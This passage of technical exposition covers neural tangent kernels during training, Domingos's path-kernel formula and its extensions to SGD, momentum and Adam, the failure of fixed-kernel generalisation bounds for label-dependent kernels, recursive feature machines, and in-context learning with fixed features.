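*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tracked the neural tangent kernel of several image networks during training. The kernel changed quickly during the first few passes through the data, then more slowly at a steady rate. Predictors using the kernel from 15% to 45% of the way through training matched the fully trained network. *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) used the kernel from the end of training in a support vector machine. On some two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10, this was much more accurate than using the initial kernel. Larger learning rates gave better final kernels.

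Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel kept improving at a constant rate through most of training, which they say contradicts earlier claims that it soon settles down. Fort and colleagues also reported that the kernel kept changing after the initial burst, so the two papers disagree less than it sounds. The practical question is whether a short period of training yields a kernel good enough to replace the network from then on.

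In the dog-and-horse experiments, Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, then extracted each final kernel and fitted it to 500 images. Kernels from networks that had seen more data were better throughout this range. When the researchers instead froze a kernel after training on a fixed number of images and fitted it to more data, its error fell more slowly than the network's. The network's advantage came from continuing to adapt its features as the data grew.

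### The path-kernel formula

Pedro Domingos showed in 2020 that a formula with kernels in it describes every model trained by gradient flow, however much its features change. The proof, which Guo, He and Morel (2026) repeat in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, starts from the exact equation for the rate at which a network's output changes. Adding up the changes from time 0 to time T gives

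f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/n)·Σᵢ ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)·ℓ′ᵢ(t) dt.

Here Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t, and ℓ′ᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss on training example i at that time. The integral of Kₜ(x, xᵢ) alone is the path kernel, which measures how similar the gradients at x and xᵢ were over training.

Domingos concluded that trained networks are approximately kernel machines. His path-kernel formula has one term per training example, as in the representer theorem, but each example's coefficient generally depends on the test input, whereas in an ordinary kernel predictor it is the same for every test input.

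For example, suppose training lasts one unit of time and the slope of the loss on one training example is −1 in the first half and −0.1 in the second. Input A's kernel value with this example is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, while input B's is 0 and then 1. Both inputs have a path-kernel value of 0.5 with the example. But the example raises the prediction at A by 0.5 and at B by only 0.05 (before dividing by n), so no single coefficient on the path kernel gives both changes.

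Domingos's formula assumes infinitely small training steps, each using all the data. Guo and colleagues extend it to practical optimisers. For SGD, they approximate the random sequence of weights with a continuous random process. They prove that the expected output satisfies the same formula, averaged over that process, with an error proportional to the step size.

Other optimisers change the weighting. Momentum carries earlier gradients forward, so the formula compares the test input's gradient at one time with the training example's gradient at an earlier time. The weight of this comparison decays exponentially with the delay, falling by a factor of about e every ten steps when the momentum coefficient is 0.9. RMSprop divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so parameters with large gradients count for less in the kernel. The printed theorem omits a square root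 in this rescaling, although the proof starts with it. Adam combines the effects of momentum and RMSprop.

The theorems require smooth networks and losses, which excludes rectified linear units. Guo and colleagues note that a network with these units is smooth as long as none of them switches on or off, but units may switch many times during training. The theorems also describe the average over random batches, while a user has the result of a single run.

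### Why the fixed-kernel guarantee does not carry over

Kernels from trained networks and path kernels both depend on the labels, so the norm-based guarantee does not apply to them directly. Its proof shows that all functions of norm at most B in a single fixed space are unlikely to fit random noise. If the labels help determine the space, the choice of space can itself fit the noise.

In an extreme example, 10,000 training inputs have random labels of −1 or +1, and the function g returns the recorded label at each training input and +1 everywhere else. The kernel K(x, x′) = g(x)g(x′) is valid and has a single feature. Under this kernel, g has norm 1, K(x, x) is 1, and the training hinge loss is zero. With B = R = G = 1, the usual bound would limit the expected extra loss from learning from a sample to 0.02. On new inputs with random labels, the average hinge loss is 1, no better than always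 predicting zero.

There are several ways to recover a guarantee:

- Learn the kernel from one part of the data and fit the predictor on another. The kernel is then fixed as far as the second part is concerned, and the usual bound holds. However, nothing ensures in advance that the target has a small norm under the learned kernel.
- Choose from a limited set of kernels and pay for the choice. With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the extra term is only about 0.03. The Barron-space bound does something similar for an infinite set of kernels, at a cost that grows with the logarithm of the input dimension.
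- Measure the error on a separate test set. This works for any predictor, but it certifies the result only after training and does not explain it.

The coefficients in the path-kernel formula depend on the test input, so the trained network need not belong to the path kernel's function space. If it doesn't, it has no norm in that space to put into a bound. The formula describes exactly how training examples contribute to a prediction, but it does not by itself imply that the prediction is good.

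### Kernels that learn their features

A kernel method can also adapt its kernel directly, without training a network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin (2024) introduced recursive feature machines in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. The method measures the distance between inputs with an adjustable matrix M, as √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)), and uses a kernel that decays exponentially with this distance. It starts with M equal to the identity matrix and alternates between two steps:

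1. Fit an ordinary kernel predictor f to the training data with the current M.
2. Replace M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training inputs, where ∇f is the gradient of the predictor with respect to the input.

The second step stretches the directions in which the prediction changes quickly and shrinks those that hardly affect it. Suppose only the first of 100 coordinates matters and all the coordinates vary equally. Initially, that coordinate contributes 1% of the average squared distance between two inputs. If the first fit is imperfect, with a mean squared slope of 1 along the relevant coordinate and 0.01 along each of the others, the new matrix raises that share to about 50%. The effective dimension used in the high-dimensional calculations falls from 100 to about 2, which makes a second fit much easier.

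Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix of a trained network's first layer, was closely related to the network's average gradient matrix. They propose that networks learn features largely by amplifying the input directions to which their output is most sensitive. On a benchmark of 121 small tabular classification tasks, recursive feature machines had a higher average accuracy than the neural networks and other methods tested.

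Each fit is a convex problem, but the full alternating procedure is not, and it depends on the first predictor having captured the relevant directions at least weakly. After the first round, the kernel also depends on the labels, so the fixed-kernel guarantee applies only with one of the remedies above.

Beaglehole, Holzmüller, Radhakrishnan and Belkin (2025) made the method practical for larger datasets in *xRFM*. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the data, each time along a direction to which a preliminary predictor is sensitive, until each group is small enough for its own recursive feature machine. The splits form a tree, which is used to assign each new input to the predictor for its group. Splitting avoids a single kernel matrix for the whole dataset and lets the predictors use different features in different parts of the data.

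A comparison of xRFM with 31 other methods included gradient-boosted decision trees, the usual choice for tabular data, and TabPFNv2, a neural network pre-trained for such data. xRFM had the best overall results on 100 regression datasets. On 200 classification datasets, it beat the boosted trees and was competitive with the best methods. Kernel methods whose kernels adapt to the labels were therefore among the leading methods for tabular data in 2025.

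### In-context learning with fixed features

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that fixed features can handle a simple form of in-context learning, which means working out a new task from a few examples in the input without changing any weights. Researchers often associate this ability with transformers, the networks behind large language models. Each input contains L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = β·xᵢ plus noise, followed by one more vector x, and the correct output is β·x. The vector β is the task. During training it comes from a limited pool, and the test uses new vectors.

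A kernel that treats the whole input as one long vector can learn to do this. When the xᵢ are random and vary equally in all d directions, the average of yᵢxᵢ is proportional to β, so the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x) is roughly proportional to the right answer. Each term is a degree-three polynomial in the input, and fixed kernels learn low-degree polynomials first. Turnbull and Simon estimate that the kernel needs about L²d²/2 training inputs to learn the sum, which is only about 600 for L = 7 and d = 5.

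With much more data, performance on new tasks gets worse again. The best predictor for the training distribution restricts β to the tasks in the pool, and the kernel approaches this predictor as it learns terms of higher degree. In experiments with frozen random features, the error on new tasks fell between about 10⁵ and 10⁶ training inputs and rose after about 10⁷. This is consistent with the generalisation guarantees, which concern new inputs from the training distribution. The kernel's error on those inputs kept falling.

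The makeup of the pool can matter more than its size. The theory predicts that memorisation relies on non-Gaussian properties of the pool, such as skew or unusually many extreme values. Turnbull and Simon built a pool of four three-dimensional tasks with mean zero and equal variance in every direction. A random-feature model trained on it performed well on new tasks after about a million inputs and showed no memorisation even after a billion.

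They then tested the prediction on transformers, which do learn features. Twelve-layer models trained on a pool of 256 tasks first did well on new tasks and later began to memorise the training tasks. Adjusting the pool so that its fourth-order statistics matched those of a Gaussian prevented memorisation throughout training, and a partial adjustment delayed it. The order in which a fixed kernel learns therefore predicted some of the behaviour of a network outside the kernel regime.

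The simple degree-three solution is approximate, and it is less accurate when the input contains few examples. Turnbull and Simon calculate that it recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the correct answer, which is 54% for L = 7 and d = 5 and 96% for L = 96 and d = 3. The theory covers linear tasks with Gaussian inputs, not natural language. They also expect feature learning to make in-context learning more efficient, so their result shows that fixed features can do the task but doesn't show that they do it as efficiently as a transformer.
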